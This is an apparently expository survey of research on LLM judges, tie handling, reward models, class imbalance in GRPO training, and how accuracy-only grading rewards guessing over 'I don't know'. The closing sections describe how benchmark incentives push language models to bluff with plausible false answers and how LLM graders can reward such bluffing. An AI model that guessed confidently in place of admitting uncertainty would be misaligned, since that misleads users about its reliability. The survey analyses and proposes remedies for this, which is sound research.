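Some benchmarks give half a point for a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, score judges this way on pairs whose labels always name a winner. They point out that a judge still scores higher on average by naming a winner whenever that choice has more than a 50% chance of being right. Of the 75 people who took a side in the example, 53% chose A, so "A" would score 0.53 on average and "tie" 0.50. Squared error favors "tie" instead. If "A" counts as a 100% forecast for A and "tie" as a 50% forecast, the expected squared error is 0.47 for "A" and 0.25 for "tie". A forecast of 53%, which matches the actual split, does only slightly better than "tie", at 0.249.

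### What a tie can mean

Two responses may be equally good, for example because they give the same correct answer in different words. Most careful readers will then vote for a tie. In other cases, people have firm but opposite preferences. If half want a short answer and half want a detailed one, the votes split evenly although hardly anyone votes for a tie. Sometimes one response is better but the judge can't tell which, perhaps because the responses are long proofs that it can't check.

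A single tie label mixes these cases. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for combining verdicts from people and models, uses one label for "tie, ambiguity, or effective equivalence". But for each pair, it estimates both the direction of the preference and the probability of a tie label. This separates a pair with a 50/50 split and no tie votes from a pair that everyone calls a tie, though neither has a winner.

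People agree less often when ties count as verdicts. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues in which two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time with ties included, and about 81% on comparisons that neither called a tie. In *MindTailor*'s own tests of emotional-support replies, pairs of AI judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time with ties and 82% to 91% without. Part of the rise is due to chance, because two judges choosing at random agree more often with two options than with three. Excluding ties also removes many comparisons on which opinions differed, so the higher figures overstate how much the judges agreed overall.

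### Can models predict how people will split?

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether language models can predict how human annotators will split. They used five datasets with several people's labels for each item. One covered hate speech, three came from a collection of posts labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and one recorded preferences between chatbot responses. They reduced every task to a yes-or-no label, so the study measures disagreement but has no tie option.

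They tried 60 setups, combining three kinds of reasoning, five model sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, prompts with and without five worked examples, and two ways of obtaining a distribution. The three kinds of reasoning came from chat models that answered directly, the same chat models asked to reason first, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which reason at length. To obtain a distribution, they either asked the model what share of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers.

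The study uses two measures of how well a model predicts disagreement. If a share p of the annotators says yes, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split. Variance correlation compares the predicted variances with the real ones across a dataset, so it measures whether the model can identify the items that annotators disagree on. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted share and the real one. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 90%, the gap is 0.30, and the predicted variance is 0.09 when the real one is 0.24. A prediction of 40% would have the right variance but would be off by 0.20.

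Each dataset supplied 1,000 random items and 200 divisive ones, on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. On the divisive items, the R1 models predicted the shares better than their chat counterparts in only nine of 50 matched comparisons (18%). On the random items, they had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons and the higher variance correlation in 40%, though the variance correlation result was not statistically significant.

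In 70% of comparisons, chat models predicted the shares on divisive items better when they reasoned first, and making the R1 models think for longer rarely had a significant effect. Reasoning in general therefore does not explain the R1 models' disadvantage, which also depends on what we compare them with. The table gives the average gap on divisive items over all five datasets and all model sizes. Smaller gaps are better.

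| Model | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, answering directly | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat model, reasoning first | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| R1 model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

All of these gaps are large. The real share on the divisive items always lies between a third and two-thirds, so a model that always answered 50% would have a gap of at most 0.17. The models weren't told that the researchers had chosen these items for being divisive, but they evidently failed to detect the division in many cases.

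In 98% of comparisons on divisive items, asking for the share gave a smaller gap than counting ten answers. This is expected because the prompt for the ten answers asked for the most likely label, so a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split should give the same label ten times. Counting answers worked better for identifying the majority label, and with that method the R1 models beat their counterparts in 62.5% of comparisons.

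ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on thousands of human label shares, beat the best large-model result on four of the five divisive sets. On the chatbot preferences, its gap was 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the best large model. Its training minimised the squared error between the predicted and actual shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach. Where annotators disagree for legitimate reasons, this training treats their label shares as the ground truth instead of following the usual practice of keeping only the majority label.

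### Why the comparison doesn't settle the cause

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases to see why R1 did worse, focusing on ones where its predictions differed from those of the chat model DeepSeek-V3. In 85% of them, R1's answers assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while V3's took account of people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single checkable answer may be the cause.

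Their comparison can't establish this, because four of the five R1 models, which account for 40 of the 50 comparisons, never received the accuracy reward that R1 did. These four are distilled models, which means that DeepSeek fine-tuned existing smaller models to imitate R1's output. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *J1*, a paper on training judges, that the distilled Llama models learned from 800,000 of R1's long reasoning traces. The distilled models may have copied R1's habits, or they may have missed something in the chat training that their counterparts received. Only the largest of the five is R1 itself, and even R1 and V3 differ in more than the accuracy reward, since R1's later training also rewarded helpfulness.

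Ni and colleagues also distinguish predicting disagreement from being well calibrated. Suppose 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other. A model that names the majority label with complete confidence is justified, because that label wins the vote, but its answer doesn't show that 40% of people disagree.

### Judges that learn from pairs with a winner

Many LLM judges learn directly from an accuracy reward. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call reinforcement learning on the correctness of the final verdict the dominant way to train them. Their experiments allow only the verdicts A and B, though they note that other projects add options such as "tie" or "unclear". With only two verdicts, the data cannot represent the 25 people who voted for a tie.

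Hong and colleagues argue that this reward works well when one criterion is enough to judge a response, such as whether code is correct. In open-ended chat, the verdict depends on which qualities the judge looks for and how it weighs them. They trained other judges on annotators' written reasons for their choices. On subjective categories, these judges scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher than judges trained with the accuracy reward. The score still measured agreement with a single preferred response, so the gain doesn't show that the judges handle divided opinion any better.

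Whitehouse and colleagues used GRPO to train judges on 22,000 pairs of responses, each constructed so that one response was better. For everyday requests, a language model produced the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. For math problems, the worse response had the wrong final answer. One of the judges scores each response separately, from 0 to 10. It earns a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score, so a tie earns nothing. The table compares this 8-billion-parameter judge with the same model before training.

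| Benchmark | Training | Right | Equal scores | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | before | 42.9% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| PPE Correctness | after | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |
| JudgeBench | before | 46.3% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| JudgeBench | after | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% |

After training, the judge gave equal scores much less often, and both right and wrong verdicts became more common. When its scores differed, it was right 57% of the time before training and 59% after on PPE Correctness, and 63% both before and after on JudgeBench. Most of the improvement therefore came from breaking ties, although the pairs it used to tie were probably harder than the rest.

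Every pair in these two benchmarks has a right answer, so a tie there is a failure to find it, and the results don't show how the judge handles two equally good responses. Whitehouse and colleagues also didn't train a comparison judge on the same pairs with a reward that gives credit for ties. No study seems to have isolated the effect of an accuracy reward on how often a judge calls a tie. That would require training two copies of one judge on the same pairs with different rewards, then testing both on a set that includes pairs people consider equal.

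### Reward models and equally good answers

Instead of naming a winner, a reward model gives each response a score. Developers usually fit the scores r to human choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The score difference that best fits the 40 votes for A and the 35 for B is log(40/35), or 0.13. A reward model can thus represent a near-tie as a small difference, which a judge limited to A or B cannot do. But training a policy on the scores magnifies the difference. With a KL penalty of strength 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 28.

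Reward models also give different scores to answers that are equally correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a set of 102 prompts called Ties, which makes up a sixth of the benchmark's overall score. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one of the correct ones.

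The score for the set is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin. A reward model passes a prompt on accuracy if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. It passes on margin if the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong answer is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5 and 3.5, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 3. The model passes on accuracy but fails on margin, because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 1.5. The leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

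A reward model can pass both tests and still score some correct answers higher than others. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures specificity, the share of equally good pairs whose scores are nearly the same. In one example, the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly above Farah.

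One remedy is to group responses with near-equal scores. The reward model scores each response several times, each time with different small random parts of the network switched off, and the variation shows how uncertain the score is. Responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other form a group and get the same reward.

Grouping raised specificity for all four reward models tested, from 42% to 53% for Skywork V1 and from 41% to 79% for GRM. But it also put some correct answers in the same group as wrong ones, so the standard Ties score fell for all four models, from 80 to 70 for Skywork V1 and from 68 to 45 for GRM.

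Viswanathan and colleagues then used both kinds of reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Grouped rewards did clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. In one of those 14, a failed run lowered the average from 52% to 33%. The tests covered mathematics and instruction following, so they don't show whether the trained models gave a wider range of equally good answers. Equal rewards would remove the incentive to answer Djokovic, but whichever correct answer starts out more common can still crowd out the rest, as with the two working programs.

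*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) preserves disagreement among raters by using a reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings for each response. The distribution had several peaks more often when human raters disagreed. With only an average score, a response that everyone finds mediocre could look the same as one that half the raters love and half dislike.

### Ties that hide a preference

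Many of judges' ties come from how they score responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses one at a time from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs. When it saw both responses together and could answer A, B or tie, it chose a tie for only 4% of the pairs.

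In 3,662 pairs, the two responses received equal scores when scored separately, but the reference labels favoured one of them. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on these pairs, ranging from 66.3% where the labels differed only slightly to 94.1% where they differed a lot. These pairs make up about seven-eighths of all pairs with equal scores, so equal scores usually did not mean equal quality.

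That is good evidence against rewarding ties for their own sake. It doesn't justify naming a winner every time, because the 78.5% excludes pairs whose reference labels were also tied. Each response also has only one stored reference score, so the labels can't show whether people disagreed. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar contrast between methods. One AI judge tied on half of all pairs when it scored them and on 2.7% when it ranked them. But when the true difference was very small, scoring, ranking and direct comparison all performed close to chance.

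A judge's probabilities for each score can reveal slight preferences without a second prompt. Most users take only the mode, or most likely score, but Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried the mean. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both modes are 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred response, the mode produced ties on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the mean picked the preferred response 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama-3.1-8B.

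The mean also came closer to divided human opinion. In another dataset, MT-Bench, several people had judged each pair. The researchers measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs with unanimous verdicts, but they measured squared error on all the pairs by comparing the judge's output with the average human verdict. Switching from the mode to the mean reduced GPT-4o's squared error from 0.145 to 0.097.

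Written reasoning removed some of this information. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring a RewardBench response, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi were measuring the judge's own uncertainty, which shrinks once it has written an argument for a particular score. Ni and colleagues found that reasoning helped chat models, but they asked those models to state how other people would vote.

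### A reward for the mix of verdicts

A reward can also depend on how often a judge gives each verdict across many pairs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of this kind, which Gnani.AI built mainly for Indian languages. The judge scores each response for helpfulness, then indicates which of the two is better and by how much.

The judge earns 4 points for choosing the right side. It loses points in proportion to how far its scores and ranking are from the labels, except that small errors are penalised more gently. It also loses half a point if its scores contradict its ranking, and gets −8 for a verdict that the software can't read. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts chose the same side, so an accuracy reward alone would have contributed nothing to the update. The distance penalties still favoured the verdicts closest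 to the labels.

The last part of the reward is a rank-balance term, which adjusts the rewards according to how the ranks are distributed across a batch. It reduced the total variation distance between the histograms of predicted and target ranks from 0.327 to 0.083 without lowering accuracy. This distance is the share of verdicts that would have to move to another rank for the two histograms to match.

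Matching the overall mix can reduce accuracy, as it did for the patients with conditions A, B and C. Raj and colleagues probably avoided this loss because accuracy depends only on which side the judge chooses, while the histogram also counts how strongly it prefers that side. A judge that outputs "much better" too often can change some of those verdicts to "slightly better" without changing which side wins.

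The result is weak evidence about ties. The judge has to pick a winner for every pair, and it could produce a balanced histogram and still give the uncommon ranks to the wrong pairs. Another model, Gemini Flash, produced the preference labels for the Indian-language pairs, and the company has not checked the judge against human preferences in those languages.

Raj and colleagues used the judge to train another model by comparing 16 responses to each prompt, and they required a winner so that no group would end up with identical rewards. But if all 16 responses are equally good, training still pushes the model towards some of them and away from others. Viswanathan and colleagues tried to remove this effect by grouping scores.

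## Rare classes in the training data

A dataset is class-imbalanced when some labels occur much more often than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model must label each patient "disease" or "healthy". A model that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate but misses everyone who is ill. Unlike the hundred patients with identical notes, these patients differ from one another, so a better model might be able to tell who is ill.

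A model trained on accuracy can neglect a rare label, such as "disease", for three reasons. Answering "disease" improves expected accuracy only when the disease is more likely than not. Training also draws fewer examples of the disease, so fewer updates come from them. Finally, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from an example if all its sampled answers earn the same reward.

### How strong the evidence has to be

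Before anyone looks at a patient's scan, the odds of disease are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is among ill patients than among healthy ones. "Disease" becomes the more likely answer only if that ratio is above 19.

Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 60% of 50 ill patients and 6% of 950 healthy ones. Of the 87 patients with a shadow, 30 are ill, so each has a 34% chance of having the disease. A model that answered "disease" for all 87 would find 30 of the 50 ill patients, but its accuracy would be 92.3%, compared with 95% if it answered "healthy" for everyone. More training on the same scans cannot change this, because "healthy" is the best answer under an accuracy reward, even for patients with a shadow.

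*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that the 50% threshold implied by accuracy shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a missed case is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + k). With k = 9, the threshold is 10%, and "disease" becomes the right answer for every patient with a shadow. Rewarding each correct "disease" with 9 and each correct "healthy" with 1 has the same effect.

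### Fewer updates, and empty ones

A model may also miss a rare class even when the evidence clearly identifies it. If each training step uses eight patients drawn at random, about two-thirds of the steps include nobody with the disease. GRPO gives a lone correct sample a large advantage, but if the model answers "disease" for an ill patient only 2% of the time, 85% of the groups of eight samples for ill patients contain no correct answer. The model then learns from an ill patient in only about one step in 17.

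The reference labels may also leave out rare cases. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that majority voting among annotators can be very accurate overall and still miss rare defects. If five annotators each independently recognise a defect 40% of the time, their majority vote records it only 32% of the time. An accuracy reward would then penalise a model for correctly reporting any of the 68% of defects that the vote missed.

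### Hospital readmissions

In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to classify contracts, reviews of conference papers and hospital discharge summaries. They first fine-tuned it on written reasoning, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right label and −1 for a wrong one. When GRPO started on the paper reviews, all eight samples were correct for 69.5% of the examples and all eight were wrong for 8.6%, so the model learned nothing from 78% of the groups.

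Their version of GRPO draws extra examples from each class, discards the groups in which every sample earns the same reward, and builds batches balanced by class. The table shows the macro-F1 scores after they removed one part at a time. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class counts equally. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the cases with that label that the model finds.

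| Training | Contracts (rarest label 11%) | Paper reviews (37%) | Readmissions (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Full method | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Without class balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Without discarding groups | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

After GRPO without class balancing, the model predicted readmission for 6% of patients, although the true rate was 22%, and it scored lower than before. The earlier fine-tuning had used balanced classes, so GRPO on the natural mix shifted the model's predictions back towards the common label.

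Rarity alone does not explain the collapse, because the contracts have an even rarer label and balancing didn't help there. The threshold for predicting readmission probably matters more. The low scores suggest that discharge summaries contain little information about who will return, so few patients have more than a 50% chance of readmission, and an accuracy reward favours "no readmission" for the rest. Balancing the two classes lowers the effective threshold from 50% to 22%, but it also gives readmissions more updates, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

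### Rare species

In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro (2026) trained a small vision-language model to name species of squirrels, damselflies and birds from photographs. They prepared the model with four kinds of supervised fine-tuning, three of them designed to counter class imbalance, and then applied GRPO with an exact-match reward. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and fine-tuning, GRPO raised accuracy on the most common species in 10 and lowered it on the rarest species in 10.

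Their remedy multiplies the advantages for each class by a fixed weight. For class c, they first compute

t_c = (n̄/n_c × error rate)^0.75

Here n_c is the number of training photographs of the class, n̄ is the average number per class, and the error rate is the model's error rate on that class before GRPO. The weight is t_c divided by its median over all classes, with a minimum of 1. Suppose the average species has 100 photographs and the median of t_c is 1. A species with 10 photographs and a 50% error rate gets a weight of 3.3, while one with 200 photographs and a 10% error rate gets a weight of 1. Including the error rate reduces the extra weight on rare species that the model already recognises.

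The table compares this method with plain GRPO and with GRPO on class-balanced samples, all starting from the same ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Squirrels: rare / all | Damselflies: rare / all | Birds: rare / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 42.9% / 57.4% | 43.5% / 57.0% | 65.8% / 78.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 42.1% / 59.3% | 43.0% / 57.0% | 67.9% / 79.2% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 52.4% / 62.0% | 47.8% / 57.5% | 71.3% / 79.3% |
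| Class-weighted advantages | 48.4% / 62.7% | 46.4% / 59.0% | 70.7% / 79.9% |

Balanced sampling helped the rare species most, while weighted advantages gave the best overall accuracy. Balanced sampling leaves fewer updates for common species, and it gave 86.7% accuracy on common squirrels, compared with 88.9% for the other two versions of GRPO.

The individual differences are small. The squirrel percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 photographs, 42 of which show rare species, so weighting gets only two or three more photographs right than plain GRPO. Rare species also make up a far larger share of that test set than of the training data, so a method that helps them raises overall accuracy more than it would on a test set with the same mix of species as the training data.

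Weighting also does nothing for groups whose samples are all right or all wrong, because it multiplies an advantage of zero. Before GRPO, 59% of the rare-squirrel examples produced both right and wrong samples, so the other 41% could contribute nothing at first, whatever their weight.

### Rare subjects

A training set can also contain few questions on some subjects. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with GRPO on 4,000 questions from four domains: mathematics, trivia, science and the sentiment of film reviews. In one run, each domain supplied a quarter of the questions. In four others, one domain supplied 75% and the other three about 8% each.

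Models trained on skewed data did better in the dominant domain and usually worse elsewhere. Their average accuracy on five tests was between 45.8% and 46.4%, less than one percentage point below the 46.7% reached with balanced data. The prompt reveals the domain, so a model has no reason to give a mathematical answer to a trivia question, even when most of its training data is mathematics. The 50% threshold therefore doesn't explain the losses. A more likely cause is that the rarer domains received a smaller share of the updates.

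DISCO multiplies rewards by log(1 + 1/p), where p is the domain's share of the data, so an 8.3% domain gets about three times the weight of a 75% one. A second factor gives more weight to questions that the model seldom gets right. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two factors together raised average accuracy from 36.5% to 40.9%. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6% when trivia dominated the training data, but accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 58.9% to 55.2% when mathematics dominated. The domain weights contributed little by themselves, changing the average by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points compared with plain GRPO in tests on three other models.

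### Balanced accuracy and its false alarms

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class. A model that answers "healthy" for everyone has a recall of 100% on healthy patients and 0% on ill ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) illustrates this with the same 95/5 split. Answering "disease" for every patient with a shadow gives recalls of 94% and 60%, and a balanced accuracy of 77%.

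*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy with a different weight for each class. With 50 ill patients and 950 healthy ones, a missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the best policy under balanced accuracy is to predict the rare class whenever the evidence is at least as likely under it as under the common one. In this example, the likelihood ratio needed to predict illness falls from 19 under ordinary accuracy to 1, and the required probability of illness falls from 50% to 5%.

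Rewarding balanced accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the only evidence is a cough, which 40% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have. Compared with calling everyone healthy, answering "disease" for everyone with a cough raises balanced accuracy from 50% to 60%. It finds 20 ill patients but also produces 190 false alarms, so ordinary accuracy falls from 95% to 78%. Recall on the disease alone would be a worse target, because a model can reach 100% by calling everyone ill.

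*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one.

| Judge | Violations found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |

Judge A finds 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if one missed violation is worse than four false alarms. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, while balanced accuracy weights a miss about 11 times as heavily as a false alarm. Someone who knows how harmful each error is in practice should use weights based on that instead.

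Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for the narrower purpose of comparing how often different models break the rules. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate, or twice its balanced accuracy minus 1. If two models' violation rates differ by 10 percentage points, judge A would measure a difference of about 6.1 points and judge B 4.9.

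Balanced accuracy does not help when the input contains no evidence about which answer is correct. For the hundred patients with identical notes, every policy has a balanced accuracy of one third, whether it always answers A, always answers C or mixes the three answers. The measure therefore removes the incentive to always answer A but does not favor any other policy.

### What reweighting does to probabilities

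Many classifiers report a probability as well as a label, and reweighting distorts it. If ill and healthy patients appear equally often in training, the reported odds of disease rise 19-fold. The classifier then reports a 50% chance of disease for a patient whose actual chance is 5%, and 91% instead of 34% for the patients with a shadow.

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) show in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* that this distortion keeps the patients in the same order. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a 50% threshold after reweighting therefore selects the same patients as a 5% threshold without it. The paper also gives constructed examples where weighting helps a model of limited complexity, such as a shallow decision tree that has to find an isolated cluster of rare cases.

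Medical data support the simpler approach of moving the threshold. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant, in a dataset where 20% were. With a 50% threshold, the standard model found 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Rebalancing the training data and lowering the threshold to 19% gave similar results, with 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours found and 74% to 78% of the benign ones cleared. But the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer.

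*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing did not improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and it raised the average squared error of their probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. In theory, a formula can correct the distorted probabilities, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration could not always repair them. The damage also depends on the rebalancing method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found slight damage from adding synthetic rare cases and severe damage from discarding common cases when the imbalance was extreme.

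Heavy weights can also make a model learn less. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, where a missed case counted 99 times as much as a false alarm. Training without the weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than training with them, in every run and at every stage of training. With these weights, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 92% for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 10%, and 99% for one whose chance is 50%. Because these predictions are so close, learning to tell such patients apart reduces the loss only a little.

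Developers can move the decision threshold after training only if the model gives a probability, and a language model trained on an accuracy reward may give only an answer. In that case, they would have to design the reward before training to penalize each kind of error by how serious it is, or have the model state a probability and base the reward on a strictly proper scoring rule.

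## Why accuracy grading makes guessing beat "I don't know"

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model knows the answers to 60 of them. On each of the other 40, its guess would have a 10% chance of being right. If it says "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average, so a leaderboard based on accuracy ranks guessing higher, even though guessing adds about 36 false answers that abstaining would avoid.

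Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements. Their proof assumes a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is correct, at least one has a chance above zero of being correct. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. This holds even when the model isn't confident. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores higher on average than "I don't know". For the patient with condition A, B or C, even the answer "C" scores 0.10 on average.

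An accuracy reward creates the same incentive in training. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to one of the 40 hard questions, and the model abstains four times and guesses four times. In 66% of such groups, every guess is wrong, so all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If one guess is right, its advantage is +2.65, while each abstention gets −0.38, the same as a wrong guess. An abstention's advantage is never positive, because its reward is always 0, the lowest possible.

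### Why pretraining is a separate cause

Kalai and colleagues also make a claim about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They prove that a well-calibrated model will make false statements even if every document is true. The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The classifier faces a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and

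error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is how often the language model generates a falsehood, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability is below 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and misclassifies half the mixture. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the model's actual rate of 364 errors in 365 tries.

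A related result covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors don't depend on grading, and a model can avoid them by always saying "I don't know", although it is then badly calibrated in the sense of δ.

The claim about grading concerns the later stages of training, which could teach the model to abstain on such questions. It shows which behaviour scores highest, but not how much this makes real models guess. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the paper, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

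### What mainstream benchmarks pay for an abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's software fix, so a broken fix scores the same as an admission that the model couldn't find one.

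The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing false statements. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers and so reward bluffing further.

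The survey covers prominent benchmarks, not a random sample. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and a few reward abstention. In one, the question is who planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene, and the correct answer is "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but a model that answers every question wrong with 0% confidence gets a perfect calibration score.

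### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a scoring rule to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 50%, 75%, and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3, and 9. On the 100-question test, a penalty of 1 cuts the guesser's score from 64 to 28, and a penalty of 3 cuts it to −44. The model that abstains scores 60 with or without a penalty. For the patient with a 60% chance of condition A, the model should answer "A" at a threshold of 50% but "I don't know" at 75%.

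Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and in 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt, and to do so in established benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. Stating the penalty lets one model score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

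A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tests this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers gave four models a safeguard in which each model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
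|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowers every model's score. Under a penalty of 1, it helps whether or not the question states the penalty, so in this experiment the penalty alone was enough to favour the safeguard. The gains with no penalty are less informative, because the researchers changed the safeguard in that case to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty improved all four models' scores even without the safeguard. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

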